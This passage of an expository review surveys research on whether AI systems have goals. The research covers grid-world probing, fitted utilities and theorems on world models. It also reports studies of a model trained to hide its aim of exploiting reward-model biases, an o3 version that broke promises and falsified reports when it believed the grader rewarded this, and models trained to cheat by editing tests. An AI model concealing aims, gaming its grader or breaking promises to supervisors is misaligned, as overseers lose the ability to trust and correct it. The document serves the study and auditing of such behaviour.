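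Activation patching can test whether the model uses the decoded information. Arghal and colleagues made pairs of 7-by-7 grids that differed in the position of the goal or the model, which changed the best move, and copied activations from one grid's run into the other's. Patching one layer at a time never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, including attempts at the tokens where the probe had read the map. Patching every layer at once changed the move, but only at the tokens for the grid itself or just before the answer. Replacing everything the model computes about the grid's symbols is close to showing it a different grid, so the effect of patching every layer reveals little about where a belief is stored.

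### Correct facts and wrong moves

A follow-up with the same model found errors that mistaken beliefs do not easily explain. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, asked the model factual questions about grids where it had made mistakes. In three cases, the model had tried to walk into a wall but, when asked separately, correctly answered that the way was blocked.

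The model may have known this when asked but not when it moved, since the questions came in a separate run. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) answers a related objection, that a probe may capture only part of the belief that governs action. If an accurate estimate is readily available but the model makes little use of it when choosing, the model is failing to turn information into action. This describes the failure well but doesn't establish whether the model lacks a skill or a goal.

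Okcu and colleagues also fitted values to the model's activations to predict moves, a form of inverse reinforcement learning. In a set of four-room grids, values fitted to the best moves predicted those moves with 96.0% accuracy on test cases. Values fitted to the model's own moves predicted them with only 45.4% accuracy. The activations therefore contain good information about which move is best, although the model often makes a different move. Part of the gap in accuracy may be because the model's mistakes are irregular and so harder to predict.

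Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, put similar questions to newer models in simulated households, customer service, web navigation and other settings. They tested 17 systems that choose from a list of actions without writing any reasoning, and GPT-6.1, which reasons first. GPT-6.1 chose a right action in 88.4% of situations. In 85% of its errors, it had answered every factual question about the situation correctly. It was more likely to act wrongly when it got a fact wrong (30% of the time, compared with about 10% when it didn't), but it misread so few situations that most of its errors occurred when it had the facts right.

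Li and colleagues warn that a model's correct answers point to a faulty decision only if those answers are enough to determine a right action. The three wall collisions meet this condition, because knowing that a wall is on the left is enough to rule out going left. Okcu and colleagues tracked the model's preferred move as it reasoned. In 66 of the 161 cases where it switched from a right move to a wrong one, its answers about the key, the door and the four neighboring squares all stayed correct. This broader result does not meet the condition, because two squares can have identical surroundings and still require opposite moves. The model could have had all six facts right and been wrong about the route.

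Li and colleagues also generated situations in which the facts do determine the action. Some systems answered every question correctly and chose perfectly when given only the facts, but their accuracy fell by 20 to 45 percentage points when they had to both extract the facts and choose an action. Ordinary program code that combined the systems' own answers picked the right action at least 96% of the time. These systems seem unable to combine what they know, since they pursued the same goal successfully when given the facts.

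### Whether the model searches

None of this shows how GPT-OSS-20B chooses a route. To look for plans, Arghal and colleagues trained a small decoder to predict the model's next ten moves all at once from its activations. Using activations from after the model had reasoned, the decoder got the next move right 66.5% of the time. Using activations from before the reasoning, it got the first five moves right in 7.3% of runs and the first seven in 3.8%. Random guessing would get five moves right about 0.1% of the time. But routes often continue in the same direction for several squares, so a decoder that extracted only the goal's approximate location would also beat random guessing.

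The search criterion also requires a choice among candidate plans, and a decoded sequence of moves is only one plan. In the Sokoban network, researchers found two routes represented at once and changed the agent's choice by editing those representations, but there is no comparable result for GPT-OSS-20B.

The search might take place in the model's written reasoning. Okcu and colleagues interrupted the reasoning at many points and made the model choose a move immediately. Its preferred move changed six times on average before settling, typically about halfway through the text. When they gave the model reasoning written for a different position, it assigned a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that reasoning had led to, and only 0.13 to 0.17 to its own original move, so the text influences the choice. If the text lists routes, counts their steps and picks the shortest, then the model and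 its text together perform a search, much as Leela's network and its search program do. The changes in preference are consistent with such a search, but also with a model that switches between moves without comparing routes. Neither study reports a test that would distinguish the two.

A different kind of task, writing code, provides better causal evidence for a represented goal. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, gave a coding model prompts that listed several steps for a program to carry out. They found 122 attention heads whose combined output encodes the next step, such as checking whether a word is a palindrome. Copying this output from a Python program into a C++ program usually made the model write the same step in C++, using different text. The model seems to work out its current step repeatedly from the prompt and the code written so far, instead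 of carrying one stored goal forward.

A similar experiment in the grid world would copy a representation of the goal's position into a grid with different walls and check whether the model reaches that position. Success would show that a represented goal guides the model's moves, but not that the model compares routes. The coding experiment doesn't show a search either, because the prompt had already listed the steps.

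## Language models: fitted preferences, hidden objectives and changed beliefs about the grader

In the grid world, the prompt told the model which square to reach. Language models might also have aims that nobody put in their prompts. Researchers have looked for such aims by asking models what they prefer, by training a model to hide an aim and then trying to expose it, and by changing what a model believes about the process that scores it.

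### From pairs of answers to a utility function

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, showed language models pairs of short descriptions of the world, asked which they would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. The 500 descriptions ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. Because these make 124,750 possible pairs, the researchers tested only some of them, repeatedly choosing the pairs whose answers would be most informative. They presented each pair in both orders and usually asked each question ten times.

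Because a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, Mazeika and colleagues treat the utility of an outcome as a random draw from a bell curve. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which measures how much the draws vary. The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If x averages 1, y averages 0 and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x with probability Φ(1), or about 84%. A fitting procedure adjusts the averages and variances until these predictions match the observed answers as closely as possible.

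Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to the answers of 23 models and measured coherence in several ways. More capable models (those with higher scores on a broad knowledge exam) gave more decisive answers that depended less on the order of the options. They also produced fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Coin flips would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models did so in less than 1%. In more capable models, the fitted utilities also predicted answers left out of the fitting more accurately, and the utility of a gamble was closer to the probability-weighted average utility of its outcomes, which a ranking alone does not require.

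Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the mean and variance of an outcome's utility from the model's activations. In the larger models, the probes predicted choices nearly as well as the fitted utilities did, which the researchers regard as direct evidence that the models represent utilities. But a model that has learned to continue human writing also needs some representation of how good or bad people find things, for example to write a plausible film review. A probe could find that representation whether or not it guides the model's own choices.

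### Wording, order and a single ranking

Some answers depend on the order of the options. On close questions, GPT-4o tended to choose the option labeled A, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favored B. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way to express indifference when a prompt forces a choice. They averaged the answers over both orders, which turned "always A" into an even split and made the fitted utilities much better at predicting held-out answers. They also translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased them, changed the labels and placed them after long software logs. In GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the utilities from the different versions correlated strongly.

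A strong correlation can still leave the sizes of the utilities uncertain, and the most widely discussed result depends on sizes. To compare lives in different countries, Mazeika and colleagues fitted

U(N) = a·ln N + b

for saving N people from each country. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate between them is e^(d/a), where d is the difference between their values of b. With a = 0.5, a difference of 1.15 means that ten lives in one country are worth one in the other. Reducing the difference to 0.35 brings the rate down to two for one, although the order of the countries stays the same. The researchers reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

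The prompt has the model choose which of two "observations" it would prefer, without stating what happens to the people in the other option, so a model could answer as if choosing which piece of news to hear. In an online discussion of the results, one reader reran the experiment with a prompt that stated what happens to both groups, and found much weaker preferences between nationalities and between religions. The study's first author replied that the new wording describes different states of the world, so the utilities should not be identical, and that rankings had been stable across many other phrasings. He agreed that the models don't have a single utility function, and added that letting them reason before answering brought the exchange rates much closer to equal.

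Similar doubts apply to surveys of models' cultural values. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested whether the results reflect the model itself or the way researchers design the evaluation, and found significant limitations in current methods.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested the assumption that a model's choices come from a single ranking with random noise. The researchers gave seven open models every pair from lists of 50 items. In one task, the models chose which of two people a runaway car would hit. If a model chooses x over y 70% of the time and y over z 80% of the time, a single ranking with the same kind of noise for every item implies that it will choose x over z at least 80% of the time. All the models broke this rule too often for chance to explain, even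 when the researchers kept the wording and order fixed.

This result counts less directly against Mazeika and colleagues because they let the noise differ between outcomes. Suppose x has a high but very uncertain utility, while the utilities of y and z vary little. The model might choose y over z almost always and x over z only 74% of the time, even if x has the highest average. But under their formula, the outcome with the higher average is always more likely to be chosen, so these preferences cannot form a cycle. GPT-OSS-20B's choices did form one in the car task, where it sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

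Chawla and colleagues often predicted choices better by assuming that a model switches between several consistent rankings. On the car task, the best description of GPT-OSS-20B's choices used the equivalent of almost four rankings, while the best description of Gemma 4 31B's used only one. At least some of the rankings may be different ways of guessing rather than competing sets of values, because the best description of OLMo 3 7B used nearly five when the model judged which of two cities has more people, a question with a correct answer. Chawla and colleagues claim only that models behave as if they had several rankings, and do not propose a mechanism.

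### Whether preferred outcomes motivate better work

A utility function fitted to answers might predict only more answers of the same kind. To find out whether it also predicts effort, Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first fitted utilities to seven models' choices about saving people or animals and about political policies. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. (A single ranking can be this accurate even if the remaining errors follow a pattern of the kind that Chawla and colleagues found.)

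The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations for an imaginary competition. The prompt promised that if a piece won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. Each outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of that model's own ranking. Three language models judged pairs of pieces without seeing the outcomes:

| Difference between the two prompts | How often the judges preferred the first version |
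|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome instead of a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal to make an effort instead of none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator instead of "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome instead of no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The 51.2% is statistically indistinguishable from chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable benefit from the preferred outcome. The prospect of saving 1,000 human lives produced no better work than having nothing at stake. The models could have done better, since the appeal to make an effort improved their work in 25 of the 28 combinations.

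An animal that presses a lever equally hard for food it likes and food it dislikes probably isn't pressing to get the food. By the same reasoning, these models were not writing well in order to bring about the outcomes they ranked highly. But a model could prefer an outcome and still doubt that the sponsor exists. The models wrote worse when the sponsor would fund harmful causes, so they took some notice of what it would fund. However, Zhou and Ackerman deliberately chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid supporting, so the drop in quality may be a form of trained refusal.

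Fitted preferences may predict other kinds of behavior better. Zhou and Ackerman cite work by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and their refusals but had mixed or no effect on task performance. Mazeika and colleagues also asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time, but these answers are still statements about what a model would do. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) distinguishes such stated preferences from those revealed by models' choices in realistic tasks, and reports that Yamin and colleagues found only moderate coherence in the revealed preferences.

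### A model trained to hide its aim

Nobody knows in advance what GPT-4o's aims are, if it has any, so a fitted utility function can't be checked against them. For *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues made a model with a known aim. They trained it to exploit flaws in reward models (programs that score a language model's responses during training) and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams of people then investigated the model.

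Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model organism from Llama 3.3 70B in three stages. They first trained the model on synthetic documents describing 52 biases of reward models, such as a preference for film recommendations, unnecessary decimal places and chocolate in recipes. Next, they sampled several responses to each prompt and trained the model to favor those that exploited more biases, leaving five biases out of this stage. Finally, they had Claude try to extract confessions, and trained the model to favor responses that hid its aim of exploiting the biases.

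After the second stage, the model exploited the five omitted biases as well as the ones it had practiced. A model that Sheshadri and colleagues trained only to imitate high-scoring responses did not extend this behavior to the omitted biases. A tester who knew only about the practiced biases might have thought the two models had the same aim. The hypothesis that the first model does whatever reward models favor predicts that it would exploit the omitted biases, while a list of its practiced habits does not.

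The model's confessions fit that hypothesis less well. Before the third stage, it readily attributed its odd habits to biased reward models. One confession mentioned that reward models give extremely low scores to responses that admit such flaws. A model that consistently sought high scores from reward models should not have admitted them. This model stopped doing so only after training that specifically favored concealment, so its later concealment is poor evidence that it was working out how to get high scores.

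After the model learned concealment, its confession rate under questioning fell to nearly zero, even when Claude already knew the biases or could write the beginning of the model's reply. Sheshadri and colleagues also had the model write the user's next message and complete a third-person description of an assistant with strange habits. These methods had revealed information about the biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples from the original model, respectively, but they essentially failed on the replica.

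Anyone who read enough responses could still notice the odd habits, such as needless decimals and irrelevant film recommendations. But those observations alone did not reveal that the habits had a common cause, and the model's denials included an innocent explanation for each one. Behavior was better evidence for people who already knew about the omitted biases and could test for them.

Sheshadri and colleagues looked for a common cause inside the model using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activations into many features that are usually easier to interpret. One feature was active both when the model exploited several different biases and when it read the training documents describing them. This suggests that the model connected its habits with what it had learned about reward models. In the original Llama, however, the same feature responded mainly to technical and scientific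 text. The researchers already knew the hidden aim when they found the feature, and they are unsure whether it would have helped an auditor who didn't. They would also need to alter the feature and observe the effect to show that it helps cause the habits.

### Changing beliefs about the grader

Researchers deliberately trained the model in that experiment to have a hidden aim. A similar aim might develop without deliberate training during reinforcement learning, because a model that tries to satisfy its grader (the automated process that scores its output) will earn high reward in almost any task. As long as the grader rewards what users want, this model behaves just like one that tries to help users.

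In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) define reward-seeking as how much a model's behavior depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. This criterion is counterfactual, so they tested it by changing those beliefs. They avoided the simpler method of stating the grader's preferences in the prompt because models can recognize such a statement as a test. In one response, a model wrote that it should side with users because graders would reward that, so its behavior alone would have looked like loyalty to users.

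The researchers instead trained models on thousands of synthetic documents, including style guides, meeting transcripts and news articles. If the documents had covered only the grader, a model might have inferred that users wanted the same thing. Højmark and colleagues therefore trained two copies of each model. In a typical pair, one copy learned that the grader rewards a certain coding style while users prefer the opposite, and the other copy learned the reverse. The grader gap is

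(rate of the style when the grader rewards it) − (rate of the style when users prefer it).

The gap is positive for a model that follows the grader and negative for one that follows users. In other pairs of copies, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law took the place of users.

They applied this method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They used three coding styles and 14 sets of tasks. On average, the gaps between the grader and users, leadership and EU law all grew from the earliest version to the latest, each with a probability of nearly 100%. But on coding tasks that included an ethical dilemma, the gap between the grader and users probably shrank. Gaps between pairs that didn't include the grader changed comparatively little on average.

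Another experiment used honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor never to use a certain editing tool, but it could not finish its task without that tool. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The last column of the table converts the gap to log odds, the difference between the values of ln(p/(1 − p)) for the two rates:

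| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap in percentage points | Gap in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

The late version's honesty therefore depended heavily on which side it believed the grader was on. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern. If the late version had followed its developers' wishes, it would have kept the promise more often when it believed leadership wanted honesty.

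### Whether the documents could change the aim

These results describe the models after the extra training, but the researchers wanted to learn about the models before it. Retraining a maze network on reversed controls raises the same problem. Højmark and colleagues reduced it by training the models only to predict text. They did not reward either copy for satisfying the grader, and the documents described what the grader and other parties preferred but did not show AI models acting on those preferences.

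The documents could still have changed more than the copies' beliefs. Both copies of the early version broke the promise much less often than the early version had before the extra training. Højmark and colleagues suspect that training on so much text about honesty and promises made both copies more honest. Comparing the copies with each other removes at least part of this effect, since both were trained on documents about someone who values honesty.

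The comparison cannot remove an effect that strengthens both copies' aim to please graders. Suppose the original model has no such aim, but reading thousands of documents about graders creates one. Each copy would then shift toward the behavior that its documents describe the grader as rewarding. The grader gap would be large, even though the original model did not aim to please graders.

Tests on models with known training provide some evidence against this explanation. Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of GPT-OSS-120B, one each to please users, the grader and OpenAI's leadership, and applied the same method. On short Python tasks, each version favored the party it was trained to please, so the documents did not make every model follow the grader. But the version trained to please users slightly favored the grader in the other three sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this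 mainly to weak training of that version and to GPT-OSS-120B's existing tendency to favor the grader.

They also tested models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained on coding tasks where the models learned to cheat by editing the tests. On one coding style, the average grader gap was 86 percentage points for the cheating version of GPT-OSS-120B and 33 for the ordinary version. For Kimi K2.5, the gap was 15 points for the cheating version and 2 for the ordinary version.

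The growth of the gap during o3's training is more convincing than its size at any one point. Every version received the same documents, so a fixed tendency of the documents to promote the grader could not alone explain the growth. But later versions might have absorbed or used the documents more readily, and they did mention the documents more often while reasoning. The average gap still grew when Højmark and colleagues counted only responses that recalled the documents correctly. However, this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early version's responses in each of the ten task sets they had added to their original four. They also did not broadly compare the models' behavior on unrelated tasks before and after the extra training, which could have revealed other changes.

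Even if the model's beliefs changed and its aim did not, the experiment doesn't identify its final goal. A model might value the grader's approval for its own sake or seek it to protect some other aim, and Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking.

### The four criteria applied to language models

Many language models have coherent preferences over described outcomes under the utility-fit criterion, which measures how well a utility function fits their answers. A good fit is informative here because Mazeika and colleagues allowed only one mean and one variance per outcome. Without such a restriction, some utility function can fit any deterministic policy. The result applies to a particular way of asking, and even then, Chawla and colleagues found preference cycles that limit how coherent the preferences are.

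It is still unclear whether these models count as agents under the prediction criterion. The fitted utilities predict new answers well, but none of these studies compares them with a description that has no goals, such as that a model answers as a typical assistant would in its training text. Zhou and Ackerman found that the utilities clearly failed to predict the quality of written work. For the model with the hidden aim, researchers measured generalization to omitted biases. The claim that a single aim predicts its behavior better than a collection of habits is an interpretation of that result under the criterion, and the early confessions are evidence against it.

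Højmark and colleagues tested the counterfactual criterion directly. The late version of o3 changed its behavior to match what it believed the grader rewarded, at least in the coding and honesty tasks they used. This result applies to an unreleased version without safety training, and it assumes that the documents changed the model's beliefs about the grader without creating the aim of satisfying it.

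No experiment here tested whether a language model meets the search criterion. The closest evidence is a response from the late version of o3 that the researchers chose as an illustration. In its written reasoning, the model considered admitting that it could not finish the task, predicted that the grader's tests would then fail, and decided instead to make a promise it would break. If this text controlled the action, the model and its text together compared options by how the grader would score them. Højmark and colleagues warn that written reasoning often doesn't correspond neatly to what a model does. They also cite work by Anthropic in which altering an internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5 changed the model's behavior and lowered its training reward. This shows that the representation can influence behavior, but not that the model uses it to choose among plans.

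## Why the criteria give different answers

The table below applies the four criteria to the five cases. "Measured" means an experiment tested the verdict fairly directly, "inferred" means the verdict follows from applying the definition to published findings, and "unknown" means nobody has the necessary evidence. The chess row covers Leela's policy network without its search program.

| Case | Utility fit | Prediction | Counterfactual | Search |
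|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze solver | Inferred: yes, if the value of cheese can depend on where it is | Unknown | Inferred: only sometimes follows the cheese when it moves | Unknown |
| Sokoban player | Inferred: yes, for getting boxes onto targets quickly | Unknown | Inferred: yes for changed walls, no for a changed step penalty | Inferred: yes, if the objective can be implicit |
| Chess network | Inferred: yes, for winning plus a preference for safety that varies with the position | Unknown | Inferred: partly, since it responds to changes in what moves achieve | Inferred: looks ahead, but no known objective selects the move |
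| Language model in a grid world | Measured: 79% to 97% of moves optimal, depending on grid size | Unknown | Inferred: yes, for rearranged grids | Unknown |
| Language models tested for preferences and hidden aims | Measured: yes for most stated preferences, with some cycles | Unknown | Measured: yes, for satisfying the grader, in a late version of o3 | Unknown |

Every entry in the prediction column is unknown because no one has compared the goal hypothesis with a good goal-free description in any of the five cases. These entries are gaps in the evidence, but some of the other entries do conflict. For example, utility fit attributes a preference for short routes to the Sokoban player, while the process that grows its paths doesn't score length.

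### Four sources of disagreement

Any record of behavior is finite, and several goals can fit it. In the maze solver's training mazes, going to the cheese and going to the top right took almost the same moves, so only new mazes could distinguish the two goals. Good scores can also hide large differences between systems. *Position* (Cherep, Singh and Maes, 2026) describes an experiment in which simple oscillators that ignored all sensors competed well with trained policies at controlling walking robots. When the sensors became noisy, the trained policies got much worse, but the oscillators kept working. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* points out that a system with a misaligned objective may also behave well because good behavior is useful to it.

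The answer also depends on the variables and level of detail a researcher chooses. When language models chose between pieces of news about lives saved, they seemed to value some nationalities far above others, but a prompt that stated what happened to both groups produced much weaker preferences. Each criterion requires its own choices. A researcher fitting utilities has to list the outcomes, and one testing counterfactuals has to decide which mechanisms to vary, so two criteria can disagree because their users have described different things.

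Goals, beliefs and abilities jointly produce actions. Many of GPT-OSS-20B's wrong moves in the grid world would have been right on the map decoded from its activations. These moves count against the goal hypothesis when scored on the real grid, but under the search criterion they could come from a sound search over a mistaken map.

One part of a system may search while the system as a whole does something else. In the chess network Leela's forgotten puzzles, the look-ahead and the final move suggest different goals.

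### Whether behavior defines goals

More experiments would settle many of these questions, but not what counts as having a goal. Adam Shimi objected to Xu's contrast between behavioral and mechanistic goals. He holds that two systems that behave the same way in every possible situation must be equally goal-directed, even if one is a giant lookup table. He argues that AI safety researchers care about goals because they want to know whether goal-directed systems would be safe and whether other kinds of system could compete with them. In his view, both questions concern only what systems do, so he wants to define goal-directedness by a system's complete behavior.

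Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, replied with an analogy to anger. Knowing that someone is angry helps you predict whether they will hit you. But two equally angry people may not be equally dangerous, because one may be tired and go to bed. A behavioral definition of anger would also have trouble with people who only pretend to be angry. Shimi answered that if someone would act exactly the same whether angry or pretending, the difference can't matter for predicting a punch. He conceded that his original argument probably fails, since safety depends on more than goal-directedness, but he kept the conclusion.

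Ngo also doubts that in practice anyone could build two generally intelligent systems that behave exactly the same unless both did basically the same thinking. An infinite lookup table would be an exception in theory, but he sees no reason to let it shape an ordinary concept, just as someone building a rocket doesn't need a concept of length that still works for parts moving at the speed of light.

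John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, objected that even if a system's danger depends only on its behavior, its goal-directedness need not. He thinks goals cause behavior, and a cause need not consist of its effects. A doctor may care about a virus only because of the symptoms it produces, but the virus is not a set of symptoms. He added that alignment researchers also need to understand what humans want, and that a behavioral definition is less obviously suitable for that.

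Much of this dispute disappears once we distinguish a system's complete behavior from its tested behavior. Shimi agrees that researchers have to examine a system's internals in practice, and Ngo values internal descriptions partly because they help predict untested behavior. In Ngo's example, AlphaGo's moves in new positions are easier to predict if you know whether its tree search is running. Wentworth's view also gives engineers good reason to look inside a network, since whatever caused its past behavior will probably affect its future behavior.

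They still disagree about the complete table, and none of the five cases includes two systems known to behave alike in every situation. Wentworth is right that Shimi's argument doesn't establish his definition. But saying that goals cause behavior doesn't specify which internal causes are goals, and the search criterion has the same problem with the Sokoban network's objective. The more useful question is whether Ngo is right that similar behavior requires similar thinking. His claim resembles Xu's convergence conjecture, and researchers have proved results related to part of that conjecture.

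### From capable behavior to a model of the world

*General agents contain world models*, by Richens, Abel and colleagues, proves that sufficiently capable agents must have learned a predictive model of their environment. The proof assumes an environment with finitely many states, all visible to the agent. The agent can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities of moving between states never change. The agent is a deterministic policy that receives a goal as part of its input. A goal may be a sequence of up to n subgoals or a choice between such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

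The proof extracts the transition probabilities by making the agent place bets. Suppose that on an icy square, the command "right" moves a mouse to the right with probability p, which the researcher does not know. She tells the mouse to give this command on this square ten times, returning after each attempt, and to bet beforehand on how often it will work. The mouse's first move commits it to either "at most r successes" or "more than r successes".

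If p is 0.7, the chance of at most six successes in ten attempts is 35%, and the chance of at most seven is 62%. As the researcher raises the threshold r from zero, a perfect agent therefore bets on more than r successes until r reaches seven, when it switches to betting on at most r. The researcher concludes from this switch that p lies between about 0.65 and 0.74. With 100 attempts, the range would be only about 0.01 wide.

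An imperfect agent may switch in the wrong place, but its guaranteed success rate limits how wrong it can be. The error in the estimate of p is at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For p = 0.7, δ = 0.1 and goals with up to 100 subgoals, the bound is about 0.07, and it shrinks as the agent masters longer goals. However, an agent that only has to bring about immediate results needs no such model. To choose the best single action, it has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely.

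The requirement that the agent do well at every goal is demanding, and Richens and colleagues tested agents that did not meet it. In a random environment with 20 states and five actions, their agents failed completely at some goals. The researchers could still recover a fairly accurate model of the environment from an agent's choices if it did well on average at long goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to partly observable environments and to agents that randomize, provided that δ is below one half. It also requires competence at far fewer goals. Randomizing therefore doesn't let an agent avoid learning about its environment, though it makes the recovered model less accurate.

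*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes good performance only on average, and proves that some tasks also require memory. Suppose two corridors end in forks that look identical. The cheese is on the left 80% of the time after the first corridor and 20% of the time after the second. A mouse that can't remember which corridor it came through has to treat the forks alike. If it always turns left, it does as well as possible after the first corridor. After the second, it succeeds 20% of the time instead of 80%, a loss of 75%. Its average loss across the two corridors is 37.5%, and any other strategy without memory loses just as much. A mouse that loses less than this must remember something about which corridor it came through.

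The memory requirement covers only distinctions that the tasks test. If the cheese were always on the left, good performance would not be evidence that the mouse remembered the corridors. Nayebi therefore describes necessity as relative to the task.

### A world model is not a search

None of these theorems shows that a capable agent uses its model to search. *General agents contain world models* proves only that the policy encodes a model, meaning that someone could calculate the transition probabilities from the agent's choices. An enormous table listing a good action for every goal and history would meet this condition, as a planner would.

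Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, use a definition that would exclude the table. A network contains a world model if a simple function, such as a linear probe, can read features of the world from its activations. The model counts as learned only if the same kind of function can't read those features directly from the input. They say that a program that predicts the board perfectly by looking up the sequence of moves does not have a model of tic-tac-toe. So people can disagree about whether a complete table has a model of the world, just as they disagree about whether it has a goal.

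The theorems do not show that an agent stores an objective of its own, either. In the icy maze, the researcher supplies the goal and relies on it to interpret the mouse's bets. If the mouse were pursuing something else, it might bet for other reasons, and her estimate of p could be badly wrong. Planning derives a policy from a goal and a world model, inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a world model, and Richens and colleagues derive a world model from a policy and a goal.

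### Predicting an agent after a change

An observer often knows much less, perhaps only how an agent has behaved while pursuing one objective in one environment. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask what such an observer can conclude about the agent's choices after the environment changes. They generously assume that the agent maximizes expected utility according to an internal causal model, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the original environment.

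In their main example, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B. Blood pressure also affects recovery. Among the 40% of patients whose blood pressure is in a certain range, treatment B cures everyone and treatment A cures half. The developers then consider using the AI for people who take a second drug that puts everyone's blood pressure in that range.

The data don't show how the other 60% of patients would respond to either treatment with their blood pressure in the new range. The patients with known responses give B an advantage of 20 percentage points in the overall cure rate. The rest could shift this by up to 60 points in either direction, so the AI might believe that B is anywhere from 80 points better than A to 40 points worse. Two AIs with identical records could choose different treatments even though both want patients to recover.

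That uncertainty comes entirely from the AI's beliefs, and it grows if the observer is also unsure of the AI's objective. Suppose the AI has learned to value some stand-in for recovery, and the observer knows only that the stand-in registers success at least 90% of the time when a patient recovers. The possible advantage of B then ranges from −64 to 82 points. Bellot and colleagues show that if she knows nothing about how the stand-in relates to recovery, she can't rule out either treatment.

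This result is compatible with the theorem about general agents, because the two assume different evidence. An observer can learn far more about an agent's model of the world if the agent succeeds at a wide range of goals than if it pursues a single objective. Bellot and colleagues also prove that an agent becomes easier to predict if its model is known to be accurate in several environments, much as Amin and Singh needed several environments to identify rewards.

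### The search for a theorem about structure

A theorem would support the search criterion only if it connected behavior with planning and a stored objective. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* reports on a 2024 project that tried to formulate such a theorem. Its working definition of agent structure has three parts: a world model, a planning module that uses the model to predict the results of candidate actions, and a representation of values used to select among those results. The question is whether every program that performs well enough must have something like this structure.

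Without further conditions, good performance clearly does not imply that a program has agent structure. In a maze without loops, a program that always keeps to the left wall will reach the exit, so the environments have to be more varied than such mazes. A lookup table could also perform perfectly. The project proposes limiting the program's length to exclude tables, but if the limit is too low, no capable program will fit. The hoped-for result would give the minimum amount of agent structure a network must have, based on its size, running time and performance.

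The project ended without a theorem or even a precise conjecture. According to its report, some programs might perform perfectly with no agent structure, and a proof of this would be just as exciting as a proof of the opposite.

The project took up a question from Wentworth's *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022). In the discussion of that post, Wentworth says that a real disproof should argue that nothing basically like the claim is true. A supposed counterexample might work only under very specific conditions, and he would not be surprised if it showed that the problem needed a better description. This standard is reasonable for a claim that nobody has yet stated precisely, but it means that one capable network without a planner would not refute the claim.

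Scott Garrabrant, who posed an earlier form of the question, would accept agent-like structure in a program's history as well as in the program itself. Leela's policy network would pass this test whether or not it searches, because it learned from the results of a search. The table in the opening maze example would also pass if whoever filled it in had planned each route. This version of the claim is more plausible but less useful to an engineer who wants to know what a finished network will do.

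### Whether anyone can measure goals objectively

Even a theorem of this kind would apply only to one definition of agent structure. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that any definition captures an objective property, and they use some of their examples to criticize the maximum entropy score. In one, a mouse wanders through a grid that contains no cheese. Every strategy is equally good for obtaining cheese, so nobody can distinguish wandering from looking for cheese. The score is zero, but Rajcic and Søgaard object that zero is also the highest score any behavior could get in this grid. In that sense, all behavior there is equally directed toward cheese.

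The example shows that the score can't measure a standing desire for cheese, which a mouse presumably keeps when there is none around. Everyone who calculates the score gets zero, so the example doesn't show that it is subjective. The grid provides no evidence about what the mouse wants, but a researcher can get that evidence by adding cheese.

Rajcic and Søgaard's examples about the level of detail in a goal are harder to answer. A tennis player may want to win a match, or to win it within a certain time. A goal consists of a list of conditions, and adding a condition always produces a slightly different goal. An experimenter can separate any two of these goals if she can build a situation where they favor different actions. For example, she could offer the player a choice between a slow but certain win and a quick but risky one. But she can never test every possible condition. Rajcic and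 Søgaard are therefore right that no measurement can identify a system's goal in complete detail, but this doesn't make a comparison between two stated goals a matter of opinion.

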